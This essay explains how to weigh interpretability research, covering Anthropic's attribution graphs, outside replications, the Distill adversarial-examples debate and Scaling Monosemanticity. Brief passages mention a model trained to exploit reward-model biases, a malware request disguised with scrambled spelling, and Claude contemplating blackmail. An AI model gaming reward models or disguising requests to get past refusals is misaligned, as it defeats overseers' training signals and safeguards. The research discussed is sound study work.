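With attention and scaling fixed, one feature's contribution to a later feature is its activity times the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activity of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The sum of all such contributions is the later feature's activity, before a threshold that decides whether it switches on. The *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, with an arrow for each one and nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next words.

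Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so we can't trace influence back past them. If we follow the influence on an answer backwards, it ends either at the words of the prompt or at errors, and the share that reaches the words is the *replacement score*. One example graph in the methods article has a score of 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence starts from errors that nobody can interpret. Its completeness score, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, is 0.80. Some prompts give much worse results. When the team tried a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the team could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

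Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a different problem. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed, and leaves out the more interesting fact of why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already worked this out for induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

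The cross-layer design can also hide steps. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. On another example, also about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps in the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter paths make a graph much easier to read, but the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is less accurate.

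A full graph may have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, keeping only the nodes with the most direct and indirect influence on the answer. Their default settings usually remove about nine in ten nodes and 499 in 500 arrows, and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. For one acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by default, and 0.58 with 27.

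The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only its first letter mattered there, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. The small diagrams in the articles, which readers will mostly remember, show only the groups that the researchers considered most important. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a maths problem".

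### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tests it there. They change the activity of some features, calculate what the MLPs would then have produced, insert the result into the original model and let it finish running. If the graph is right, later features and the answer should change as the arrows indicate.

Ameisen and colleagues checked how well this works in general. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how the later features changed. The ranking of these effects agreed fairly well with the graphs' ranking (a correlation of 0.72). They also made the same change in 18L and in its local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with ideal scaling, that leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, of the squared change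 unpredicted, and the team measured an error of about 40 per cent. The predictions became much worse over more layers, so a short chain of arrows deserves more trust than a long one.

An appendix to the methods article gives a warning that applies to every test in both articles. Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, because the test uses the same arithmetic that produced the arrow from A to B. Only the effects on C and on the word could have turned out differently. Lindsey and colleagues agree, and regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. When an article shows a row of suppressed features, readers should therefore look first at the model's answer.

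The strength of the change also matters. Switching features off was often not enough, so the team set them to negative multiples of their original values. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to add synonym features at six times their normal activity. Ameisen and colleagues think they need such large changes because their tests capture the mechanisms incompletely. They also often tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which gave them some freedom to find a result. But Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

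An intervention that changes a model's answer shows that the features involved contributed to the answer, but not that they were the main reason for it. Other researchers had trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One was a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for the reward models' biases contributed only weakly, and ordinary recipe features contributed more. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

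### Two findings compared

Two of the case studies are short enough to check in full. In one, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the other, it continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

| | Finding a state capital | Planning a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claim as worded | "in this example, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", alongside a shortcut | Haiku "often activates features corresponding to candidate end-of-next-line words" before writing the line, and uses them to compose it |
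| Prompts examined | One sentence about Dallas, a matching one about Oakland, and other places for further swaps | One couplet in detail, an unstated number of other poems, and 25 poems for an injection test |
| Intervention | Suppress each group of features; replace the Texas features with California ones | Suppress the "rabbit" features at the line break; inject "rabbit" or "green" features into the 25 poems |
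| Result | With "Dallas" suppressed, Haiku names other state capitals; with California features, it answers "Sacramento" | The couplet ends in "habit" instead; in the injection test, the line ends with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases |
| Alternatives left open | The shortcut may do much of the work, and Haiku may answer other such questions by shortcut alone | Haiku may plan in only some poems, or the transcoder may miss some of the plans |

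The best evidence in the Dallas case is that replacing the Texas features with California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This should not happen if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, because there would be no Texas step to replace. The researchers took the California features from the Oakland prompt, where they played the role that the Texas features played for Dallas. Suppressing the "say a capital" features also made Haiku give answers that were not capitals, which supports the other half of the claim. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed stronger injections. The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, and the tests don't show how much of the answer depends on them. The evidence therefore supports no more than the paper's own statement that the two routes coexist.

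The rabbit finding surprised the researchers, who had expected Haiku to improvise and pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. People are less likely to imagine a pattern that contradicts their expectations. The team also ran a good control by making the same change at each of the other words, and the change affected the ending only when made at the line break. The planned word affected the middle of the line too. The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more likely, and suppressing them changed the wording that led up to the ending.

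The injection test is weaker evidence of planning than its 70 per cent success rate suggests. Lindsey and colleagues print eight lines as examples of success, and none rhymes with the line before it. "The silver moon casts its gentle light," is followed by "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The injected features did control the ending, but they also overrode the rhyme that planning is supposed to achieve. One of the eight lines, written after an injection of "rabbit", ends in "hare". The team may have counted words with the same meaning, or included this example by mistake. The test shows that researchers can choose the last word of a line by injecting features at the line break. Evidence that Haiku itself chooses the word there has to come from the original couplet and the other poems in which the team found planned words.

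Lindsey and colleagues say the model plans because features for two possible last words are active before it writes a line, and the one it favours shapes that line. That is a reasonable use of the word, but most people mean much more by planning, so anyone who repeats the claim should say which meaning they intend.

### One prompt or a general habit

A reader who fully accepts the test on the carrot couplet can be very sure that Haiku chose its rhyme in advance there. That still leaves the question of how sure they should be that Haiku usually does this.

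If Haiku plans in a share p of all couplets, the chance of finding planning in all n couplets picked at random is pⁿ. Values of p that make this chance less than 5 per cent are hard to believe. One success in one couplet would rule out only shares below 5 per cent, so Haiku might plan in one couplet out of ten or in all of them. Ten successes out of ten would rule out shares below about 74 per cent, and a hundred out of a hundred would rule out shares below about 97 per cent. A published example is weaker evidence than a randomly picked one, because authors choose which examples to show.

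The other poems provide some further evidence. In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues say that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words or that Haiku may not always plan. If the transcoder detects a fraction d of the plans and never reports a false one, Haiku plans in 0.5/d of the poems. That is half of them if d is 1, about 63 per cent if d is 0.8, and all of them if d is 0.5. Nobody has measured d, so the evidence supports saying that Haiku often plans, but not that it always does.

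The same calculation shows why "routinely" is poorly supported. Even if every graph the team could interpret had shown several internal steps, that would cover about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the other three quarters, the claim is a guess. The method fails when the important step is a choice of where to look, so the model may handle those prompts differently.

The findings article also makes a claim based on a proper sample. In the model trained to please reward models, one feature represents the reward models' biases. It was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried. When they used the same 100 questions and statements without the chat format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris. By the calculation above, the feature is active in nearly all chats of this kind. Activity doesn't show that the feature affects the answer, which the team tested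 in only three examples. In one of these, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of an unrequested extra verse from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent. Anyone citing this work can say that the feature is generally active in such chats, but can claim effects on the answer only in the three examples.

The steering result for poems lies in between. Seventy per cent of 25 is not a whole number, so the team probably tested two injected words in each of 25 poems and succeeded in 35 of the 50 cases. The true rate would then be between about 56 and 81 per cent, or in a slightly wider range, since the two results from one poem are not independent. The claim is general, but only about what researchers can make Haiku do.

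### Stated limits and the weakest step

Long articles have room to report tests that didn't turn out as predicted, which a short paper would probably omit. For example, Lindsey and colleagues propose that Haiku declines to name an unfamiliar person's sport because its "can't answer" features are active by default, and that features for known people switch them off. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku invent a sport for a fictitious Michael Batkin, as the explanation predicts. But when they activated the "unknown name" features in a question about Michael Jordan, Haiku still didn't refuse. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

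Ameisen and colleagues are similarly open about addition. Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by working out the answer's last digit separately from its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. They report both results and warn against reading too much into the first. They also looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during", but found none that was active in all twelve prompts it completed with that word.

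A reader has to gather the case against a claim from many places. The remark about half the poems is in a footnote to the rhyme section. Lindsey and colleagues mention in another footnote that some tests cannot fail, and the fuller explanation is in an appendix to the other article. The 50 per cent match is from one model and the findings are from another. None of this is hidden, but very few people will read all of it, and the small coloured diagrams are much easier to remember.

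You can find the weakest step behind a claim by listing the steps and writing next to each one the number or test that supports it. For the rabbit finding, the steps are the features' names, the pruned graph, the hand-made diagram, the test on the couplet, and the generalization from this couplet to other poems. The test on the couplet is strong. It also supports the earlier steps, because suppressing the "rabbit" feature would have been unlikely to steer the line away from "rabbit" if the feature were badly mislabelled. The generalization to other poems is clearly the weakest step, because its only support is "about half", with no count.

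Feature labels may be the least reliable part of the evidence for claims about vaguer features. The authors found mistakes in their labels for addition, the one area where they could check a feature's meaning exactly, by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had first labeled these features in the usual way, from examples of text, and made "numerous mistakes". One feature they thought meant "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse the problem must be with dozens of slightly different features for refusing requests, where no such plot is possible. Even good labels would not prove that a graph is the only explanation that fits.

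Readers can check some of these claims themselves by searching the full interactive graphs, which the articles link to, for nodes that the small diagrams leave out. They can also use the software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to draw new graphs for openly available models. Training a new transcoder takes more computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one high-end H100 chip for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Outsiders can't do the same with Haiku, so those who doubt the rabbit finding have to look for planning in a different model.

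## Finding replications and outside criticism

When no journal tests an article, testing is left to its readers, who may or may not do it. Their results end up in preprints, code repositories, forum comments and social media threads. The original page rarely links to these results, so anyone who wants to rely on the article has to search for them.

### Where to look

The quickest way to find replications and criticism is to search for the article's exact title on a general search engine and on Google Scholar, which lists the works that cite it. Most citing papers mention a result without testing it, so a high citation count is weak evidence that the result is right. Papers with words such as "replicating", "revisiting" or "sanity checks" in their titles are worth opening first. A good survey can also save time. For example, Barez and colleagues made a chart of interpretability methods that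 uses different colours for formally published work and work without peer review, and they released notebooks that reproduce key findings.

If the authors released code, its repository usually has a public list of problems users have reported, which shows whether outsiders got it to run. A few groups also collect replications in one place. For example, Second Look Research aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

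Forum comments are harder to search, but some contain experiments that readers of the paper alone would miss. Lan and colleagues describe a LessWrong comment on a well-known circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to work out who receives an object in a sentence. The commenter retested the circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. The argument about Heap and colleagues' sparse autoencoders for random networks took place partly on X, where one researcher replied that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". Such threads can disappear, so it is worth saving copies of any that matter.

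Replications differ in what they test. Running the authors' code on their data tests only whether the code produces the published numbers. Writing new code from the description also tests whether the result depends on a detail the authors left out. Trying the idea on a different model tests whether it generalizes. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because researchers get little credit for checking other people's work and may not have tried.

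### An open argument in Distill

The best-documented case is a discussion that Distill organised in 2019 about *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 6 May 2019). Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks use patterns that people can't see but that do help to classify images, and that an attacker fools the network by changing those patterns. They called the patterns non-robust features, because a tiny alteration can flip them. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as a flaw in the network.

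Their most surprising experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the result might look like a dog labelled "frog". A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Since what a person would see in the training photographs didn't match their labels, the network must have learned something useful from the alterations.

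*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments with the original authors' replies, and was published three months after the paper it discusses. Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, the editors at Distill, invited responses from people already working on the results and from experts in the subject. The editors write that some respondents spent weeks on replications and new experiments. Each comment had its own permanent identifier and suggested citation, so its author could list it as a publication.

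Replication is a particular worry in this field because the same researchers have to build both the attack and the defence, and even careful researchers can use a weak attack by accident. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran both started out sceptical, but each wrote their own version of the mislabelling experiment and it worked. Nakkiran found that it still worked when he varied the details. The original team had released their code, models and data, which made the checking much easier. Goh and Nakkiran were not part of that team, which was at MIT, but both had positions at OpenAI, thanked each other for technical discussions, and thanked Olah, so their replications were less independent of each other than of the paper. No respondent reported a failed attempt, but someone who had failed and was not invited would not appear in the discussion.

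#### What the new experiments found

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tests a more mundane explanation, that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, visible cues and the new network learned those. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten cues that small alterations cannot flip, using two versions of the mislabelled data. The wrong class was random in the first version and followed a fixed rule in the second, where every dog was labelled "frog".

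| | Wrong class chosen at random | Wrong class set by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy Goh gives for the original experiment | 88 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Accuracy using only the ten visible cues | 23.5 per cent | 6.8 per cent |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

Visible cues therefore leaked into the random version, and Goh warns readers to treat it with caution. He calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a better classifier might find more leakage. In the fixed-rule version, the visible cues made the classifier do worse than guessing, as expected when every visible dog is labelled "frog". Those cues therefore cannot explain that version's 44 per cent, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it. The original authors replied that they had shared his worry and had designed the fixed-rule version partly to rule it out.

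Nakkiran's comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), was more critical. He built alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. With a limit on how much each pixel could change, the standard method fooled its target 99.6 per cent of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's alterations fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time but a fresh network only 0.8 per cent of the time. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment. A network trained on photographs with the standard alterations classified 23.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 2.5 per cent for one trained on photographs with his alterations. His alterations were bugs, because they exploited flaws peculiar to one network and contained nothing useful to learn.

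The original authors, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that these examples come purely from the data, and they promised to update the paper to make this clear. Their main point still holds, because fixing the bugs in a network won't remove its vulnerability if some of that vulnerability comes from useful patterns. But the version in the NeurIPS proceedings has the same title, and its abstract still includes the claim that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features". Someone who reads only the abstract will get the stronger claim.

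The replies are generous and describe nearly every comment as support for the paper. This is often fair, but it understates some disagreements. Nakkiran objected that the paper's formal definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous" because every dataset has such features under it, and the reply to him does not address this. Readers should therefore read the comments and not rely on the summaries, which the original authors partly wrote.

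### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

Anthropic's circuit tracing articles of March 2025 were harder to test because nobody outside the company could inspect the model's internals. Outsiders could still test the method on other models, and later in 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described the results in a joint report on Neuronpedia. Its 18 authors come from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

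That list of organisations suggests more independence than there was. Four of the 18 (Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall) had also co-written the original articles, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had reviewed an early version of one. Three groups wrote software for the method:

- People in Anthropic's own fellowship programme wrote Circuit Tracer, the library that most outsiders use. It is a separate implementation, but its authors had a tie to the company.
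- EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library, called Attribute.
- Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use, and borrowed only Anthropic's software for displaying the graphs.

The EleutherAI and Goodfire versions are the more independent tests. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Ameisen wrote the section of the joint report that says these efforts "reproduced many of the findings", and Ameisen was also the first author of the original methods article. Their general conclusion may well be right, but the individual results are better evidence.

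#### What the other groups reproduced

The clearest match is the prompt about Dallas. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 had to complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". According to its graph, the model first activated features for Texas and then features that push it to say "Austin", and it also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's team had found the same two routes in Haiku. The joint report relies on the graph alone and doesn't include a test like the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento". Readers can run such a test themselves because the model and the library are both open.

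The groups also found mechanisms that the original articles had not covered. For example, a small Llama model from Meta has features that mark where a clause ends. They affect how it processes a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", in which "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. When researchers altered these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

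Later tests also supported one of the original design choices. Ameisen and colleagues had argued that cross-layer transcoders work better than separate transcoders for each layer. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues compared many designs on GPT-2 with 260 prompts, and the cross-layer ones generally did better, even when both kinds had about the same number of parameters. The separate ones weren't dramatically worse, though, and they take much less compute to train.

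#### What they could not reproduce

Goodfire's test is the most informative because its team could compare the graph with the neurons that Hanna's group had already found in GPT-2 Small for the sentence about the war that began in 1711. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and drew a graph for this sentence without using the earlier result. The graph correctly led to features that promote larger numbers, but the overall picture was messier than the one Hanna's group had found. One feature affected the answer only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, and another only when they were 11, which looks more like a table of special cases than a general comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the sentence needs, but still ranked 14th of 137 features by influence on one of the answers.

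It is unclear which picture is more accurate. Goodfire's researchers chose their features from a single prompt, and they think combining more prompts, as Hanna's group did, might remove some of the distracting features. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the narrow features to the way transcoders learn, since the pressure to use few features may split one general rule into many specific ones.

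Addition shows a similar problem. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show no spiral, but do show features that look up particular combinations of numbers. The joint report warns that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, so a graph may predict the model's answer correctly and still misdescribe how the model arranges numbers. The picture of Haiku adding 36 and 59 came from the same method and may have the same fault.

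None of the report's examples shows a small model choosing a rhyme before writing the line. The closest example involves finding a word that rhymes with "bent". The models used features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the correct ending, and the researchers could not tell whether the models work this way or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several. They admit that the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than the ones in Haiku. In many graphs, errors still blocked the paths they wanted to trace.

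### Two accepted papers, two explanations

Peer review doesn't always settle such questions either. The two conflicting papers that Lan and colleagues mention studied a very small network trained on a very simple task. The network receives two permutations, which are ways of reordering a list, and has to output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. A list of five items has 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

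*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the network with representations, a tool from algebra. A representation assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network turns both permutations into matrices, multiplies them, and looks up which permutation matches the result. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper in 2023.

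ICML accepted a different explanation the next year. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same network and training setup. They found neurons that each check one simple fact, such as whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. In their example, the permutation applied first contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where it moves item 5. The second permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place's item it moves to place 1. The two numbers cancel exactly when the second permutation picks up item 5 from where the first one left it. If the total isn't zero, the answer is no. With 25 such checks, one for each item and place, the network can identify any permutation of five items. (A coset, in the simplest case, is the set of all permutations that put a given item in a given place.)

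Stander and colleagues described their work as a complete reverse engineering of the network. They also wrote that, even in a setting this simple, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

The second remark has held up better. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier papers had missed, though each had described part of the same mechanism. The network does use representations, as Chughtai's team had said, but the representations' grids act on a small set of points that the network has learned, and each permutation only shuffles these points. With four items, the points can form the corners of a tetrahedron. With five, they are five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space. A neuron that tracks one of the five points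 can give only five different values, because the point can land in only five places. This is why Stander's team saw neurons with a handful of fixed values, one for each coset.

Wu and colleagues also compared the explanations with a test that doesn't depend on which one sounds better. They wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every question. A false explanation can make this minimum too low to be useful, but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on five items, and the check ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 questions. Using the earlier explanations alone, they could not prove any useful minimum faster than by trying every question.

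This is strong evidence for the new explanation in those 45 per cent of networks. For the rest, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose. The researchers wrote the programs that tested their rivals' explanations, and probably put more effort into the one for their own, so it would be good to see the earlier authors attempt a proof. Wu and colleagues call their work only a step towards a unified explanation.

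ICML's reviewers could easily have found both papers convincing even if they did their job well, because reviewers judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and usually don't have time to train the networks again. Researchers found the answer by spending months on the same small networks, and it took about 20 months from the first paper to the third. They could do this because anyone can train such a network and look at every number inside it.

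### What kind of review would help

Despite these cases, peer review has advantages. It spares readers many weak papers, and a reviewer can insist that authors address earlier work, which nobody can do on a laboratory's website. The comparison in Stander's paper is a good example of addressing earlier work, though I can't tell whether a reviewer asked for it.

Peer review is slower and catches less than its reputation suggests, as Distill's editors had also come to suspect. The open discussion of the adversarial examples paper produced two reimplementations, several new experiments and a retraction of two unintended claims before NeurIPS published it. Few conference reviewers have time to do that much.

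Lan and colleagues want to keep peer review and add continuous public review. They propose a website where anyone can post a replication, a failed experiment, a half-finished result or a criticism of one figure. Good practices from the site would become shared guidelines, which auditors could later use. Another tool would record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would mark down every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. AI agents could help trace these chains and rerun code, with people checking their work.

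They anticipate the objection that shared standards would stifle a young field. They answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that nobody should treat a passed checklist as proof. They also answer people who think a method is good enough if it works in practice. Someone has to define "works", and a method that steers a model well on one benchmark may fail in conditions the benchmark leaves out.

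The harder problem is getting people to take part. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and doesn't have any yet. They hope public profiles will attract researchers, who could show their reviews and replications to employers as programmers show their code. Forums are open to everyone, but some technical posts there get no comments. Distill's discussion worked because an editor approached particular people, gave each of them a citable publication and had the original authors reply. Those conditions are easier to copy than a whole platform. A laboratory that publishes its own research could arrange them now, ideally with someone outside the laboratory choosing the critics.

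### What nobody outside can test

All three cases depended on access to data or models. Goh and Nakkiran had the original data, Goodfire had GPT-2, and Wu's team could train its own networks. For Claude models, outsiders have the published text and graphs, and can talk to the model while Anthropic offers it. They can't switch a feature off, draw a graph for a new prompt or train another transcoder to see whether it finds the same features. The table applies this to the main claims about circuit tracing.

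| Claim | Can outsiders test it? | Result in the 2025 joint report |
|---|---|---|
| The method produces readable graphs | Yes, on open models | Yes for several small models, with errors and missing pieces |
| Cross-layer transcoders work better than separate ones | Yes, on open models | Yes for GPT-2 and a small Llama model |
| Haiku completes the Dallas sentence with "Austin" | Yes, while Anthropic offers the model | Not tested |
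| Haiku gets there through a Texas step | No, but they can look for the step elsewhere | Gemma 2 has a similar step and a shortcut |
| Haiku often chooses a rhyme before writing the line | No, but they can look for planning elsewhere | No example of it |
| The graphs gave insight for about a quarter of the prompts | No, because this is the team's judgement of its own trials | Not tested |

Positive evidence from open models counts for more than negative evidence. If Gemma and several models from other companies all pass through a Texas step, Haiku probably does too, since companies train their models in broadly similar ways on similar text. But if a small model doesn't plan its rhymes, Anthropic's researchers can fairly reply that it isn't capable enough. So an outsider can support a claim about Haiku but can hardly ever refute it, and an article about a closed model may go unchallenged for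 a year even if it is wrong.

Access to the model isn't always enough either. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 1 billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. There are ways round this, such as processing the text in smaller batches, but large open models are still out of reach for many university groups.

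Anthropic could close some of the gap without releasing the model. Outsiders could write prompts and record their predictions, and the company could then run the prompts and publish every result. For the rhymes, a few hundred couplets chosen by someone else would be enough to replace "about half" with a more precise figure.

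## Allowing for the lab's interests and publicity

Anthropic employs the people who write for the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, sells the models they study, hosts their articles and announces the results. A university group may also badly want its method to work, but it rarely sells what it measures. Anthropic gains if customers believe it understands its product, if governments regard it as careful, and if good researchers want to work there. Its researchers have salaries, and probably shares, that depend on how the company does.

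A lab's interests can influence which questions its team asks, which examples it shows, how it words the summary, and how many people hear about the work, but they don't change what an experiment measured. They also conflict. A story about Claude contemplating blackmail might put off a bank that was considering it, but it also makes the company look candid about dangers. Guessing at motives is therefore less useful than comparing what the company and others wrote about the same experiment.

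### Following a claim from place to place

Readers can spot exaggeration by comparing how the main claim is worded in the part of the article that reports the experiment and its limits, the article's title and summary, the company's announcement, and the press. Some versions may drop a condition such as "in these tests", extend the claim from one model to all models, or replace "suggests" with "shows". They may also add a consequence, such as safer AI, that nobody tested.

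The first version that broadens the claim usually shows who is responsible. A journalist may have exaggerated a careful summary or accurately copied one that was already exaggerated. In both cases the authors' evidence supports only the narrowest version, and any broader version needs separate evidence.

### The claims of Scaling Monosemanticity

On 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. (A monosemantic feature has a single meaning.) The team had done the same with a one-layer toy model eight months earlier, but many people doubted that the method would work on a large model. On Sonnet it produced features for sycophantic praise, security flaws in code, and deception, among many others.

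*Scaling Monosemanticity* begins its list of key results by stating, without qualification, that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models. The body of the article, under "Inability to Evaluate", admits that it is unclear whether the research is getting at "the fundamental thing we care about". The summary is more careful about safety, and warns against reading too much into features for lying or bioweapons, because knowing about lies is different from telling them.

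Outside the company, the warning tended to disappear. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, wrote of "big advances" and "millions of understandable features". The autoencoders did have millions of features, but nobody can have inspected more than a small share of them. *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a blog post from the United Nations University, describes the work as paving the way for "more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies". The safety claim therefore grew mostly outside the article, while one other claim grew in the article's own list of results.

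Two years later, Templeton and 25 co-authors (2026) posted the article on arXiv. The abstract says that the set of features is incomplete and that the authors "lack rigorous methods" for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Anyone who cites the result now should cite that sentence too.

### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would and wouldn't do, with a probability for each. On the day the paper appeared, he judged that it had done the three things he had thought more likely than not, and none of the other seven. He still gave it a score of −0.74 and wrote that it had underperformed his expectations.

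Under his rule, an outcome that he gave probability *p* earns 1 − *p* points if it happens and −*p* if it doesn't. Suppose he gave one outcome 0.9 and another 0.3, and only the first happened. The article scores 0.1 for the first and −0.3 for the second, a total of −0.2. Both probabilities were on the right side of 0.5, but he had expected 1.2 outcomes and got one.

The total is the number of outcomes that happened minus the sum of the probabilities. Three outcomes happened and his score was −0.74, so his ten probabilities added up to 3.74. If the probabilities are honest, the average score is zero, because *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0.

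A shortfall of 0.74 is small. If Casper had given the three likely outcomes 80 per cent each and the other seven about 19 per cent each, and they were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 1.25 in either direction. The judging matters even more, because changing the verdict on any one prediction moves the score by one point, whatever its probability. Casper counted the article's safety-related features as a proof of concept for a useful task, but not as finding and removing a harmful behaviour competitively. A more generous judge who also counted the second would have scored it +0.26.

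The number measures one well-informed person's disappointment, so it can't show that anything in the article is false. One commenter compared it to a share price, which can fall after a profitable year if investors had hoped for more. Predictions are more useful for fixing in advance what would count as an impressive result. Most readers could do this in ten minutes from the title alone, by writing down a few outcomes that would change their mind, such as "beats a simpler method on a task chosen beforehand", giving each a probability, and deciding how they will judge it. Without such a list, readers can easily be impressed by whatever the authors chose to show.

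#### What he objected to

Casper's objections matter more than his score. He called the article "full of brilliant experiments" but thought it was mostly illustrative examples and hand-picked proofs of concept. The team had shown that it could change Claude's behaviour by turning features up or down, but had not compared this method with others, such as fine-tuning, model editing and simpler forms of steering. He also thought the team was looking where results were easy to find. A fairer test would have someone else choose the edits first, and then try to make them with the autoencoder's features.

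He complained that the summary's general claims oversold the results, and that the article left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as the study in which one BERT neuron seemed to have three meanings. He wrote that peer review would normally catch such problems, but Anthropic doesn't take part in it. He also wrote that staff always seemed to greet each release by announcing groundbreaking progress and a model even more interpretable than they had thought, and then adding that more work remained. He was beginning to wonder whether "safety washing", or work that mainly makes a company look responsible, explained the team's approach better than practical safety work did.

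#### The replies

Several commenters defended Anthropic, and some of their points are strong. Casper had blamed the company's presentation for a policy memo from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. A commenter answered that the misreading was the firm's fault, since the paper plainly lists its limits and Chris Olah had told the New York Times that many other challenges lay ahead. The timing supports the defence, at least for this article. Casper cited the memo on the day the article appeared, so the memo must have drawn on earlier work.

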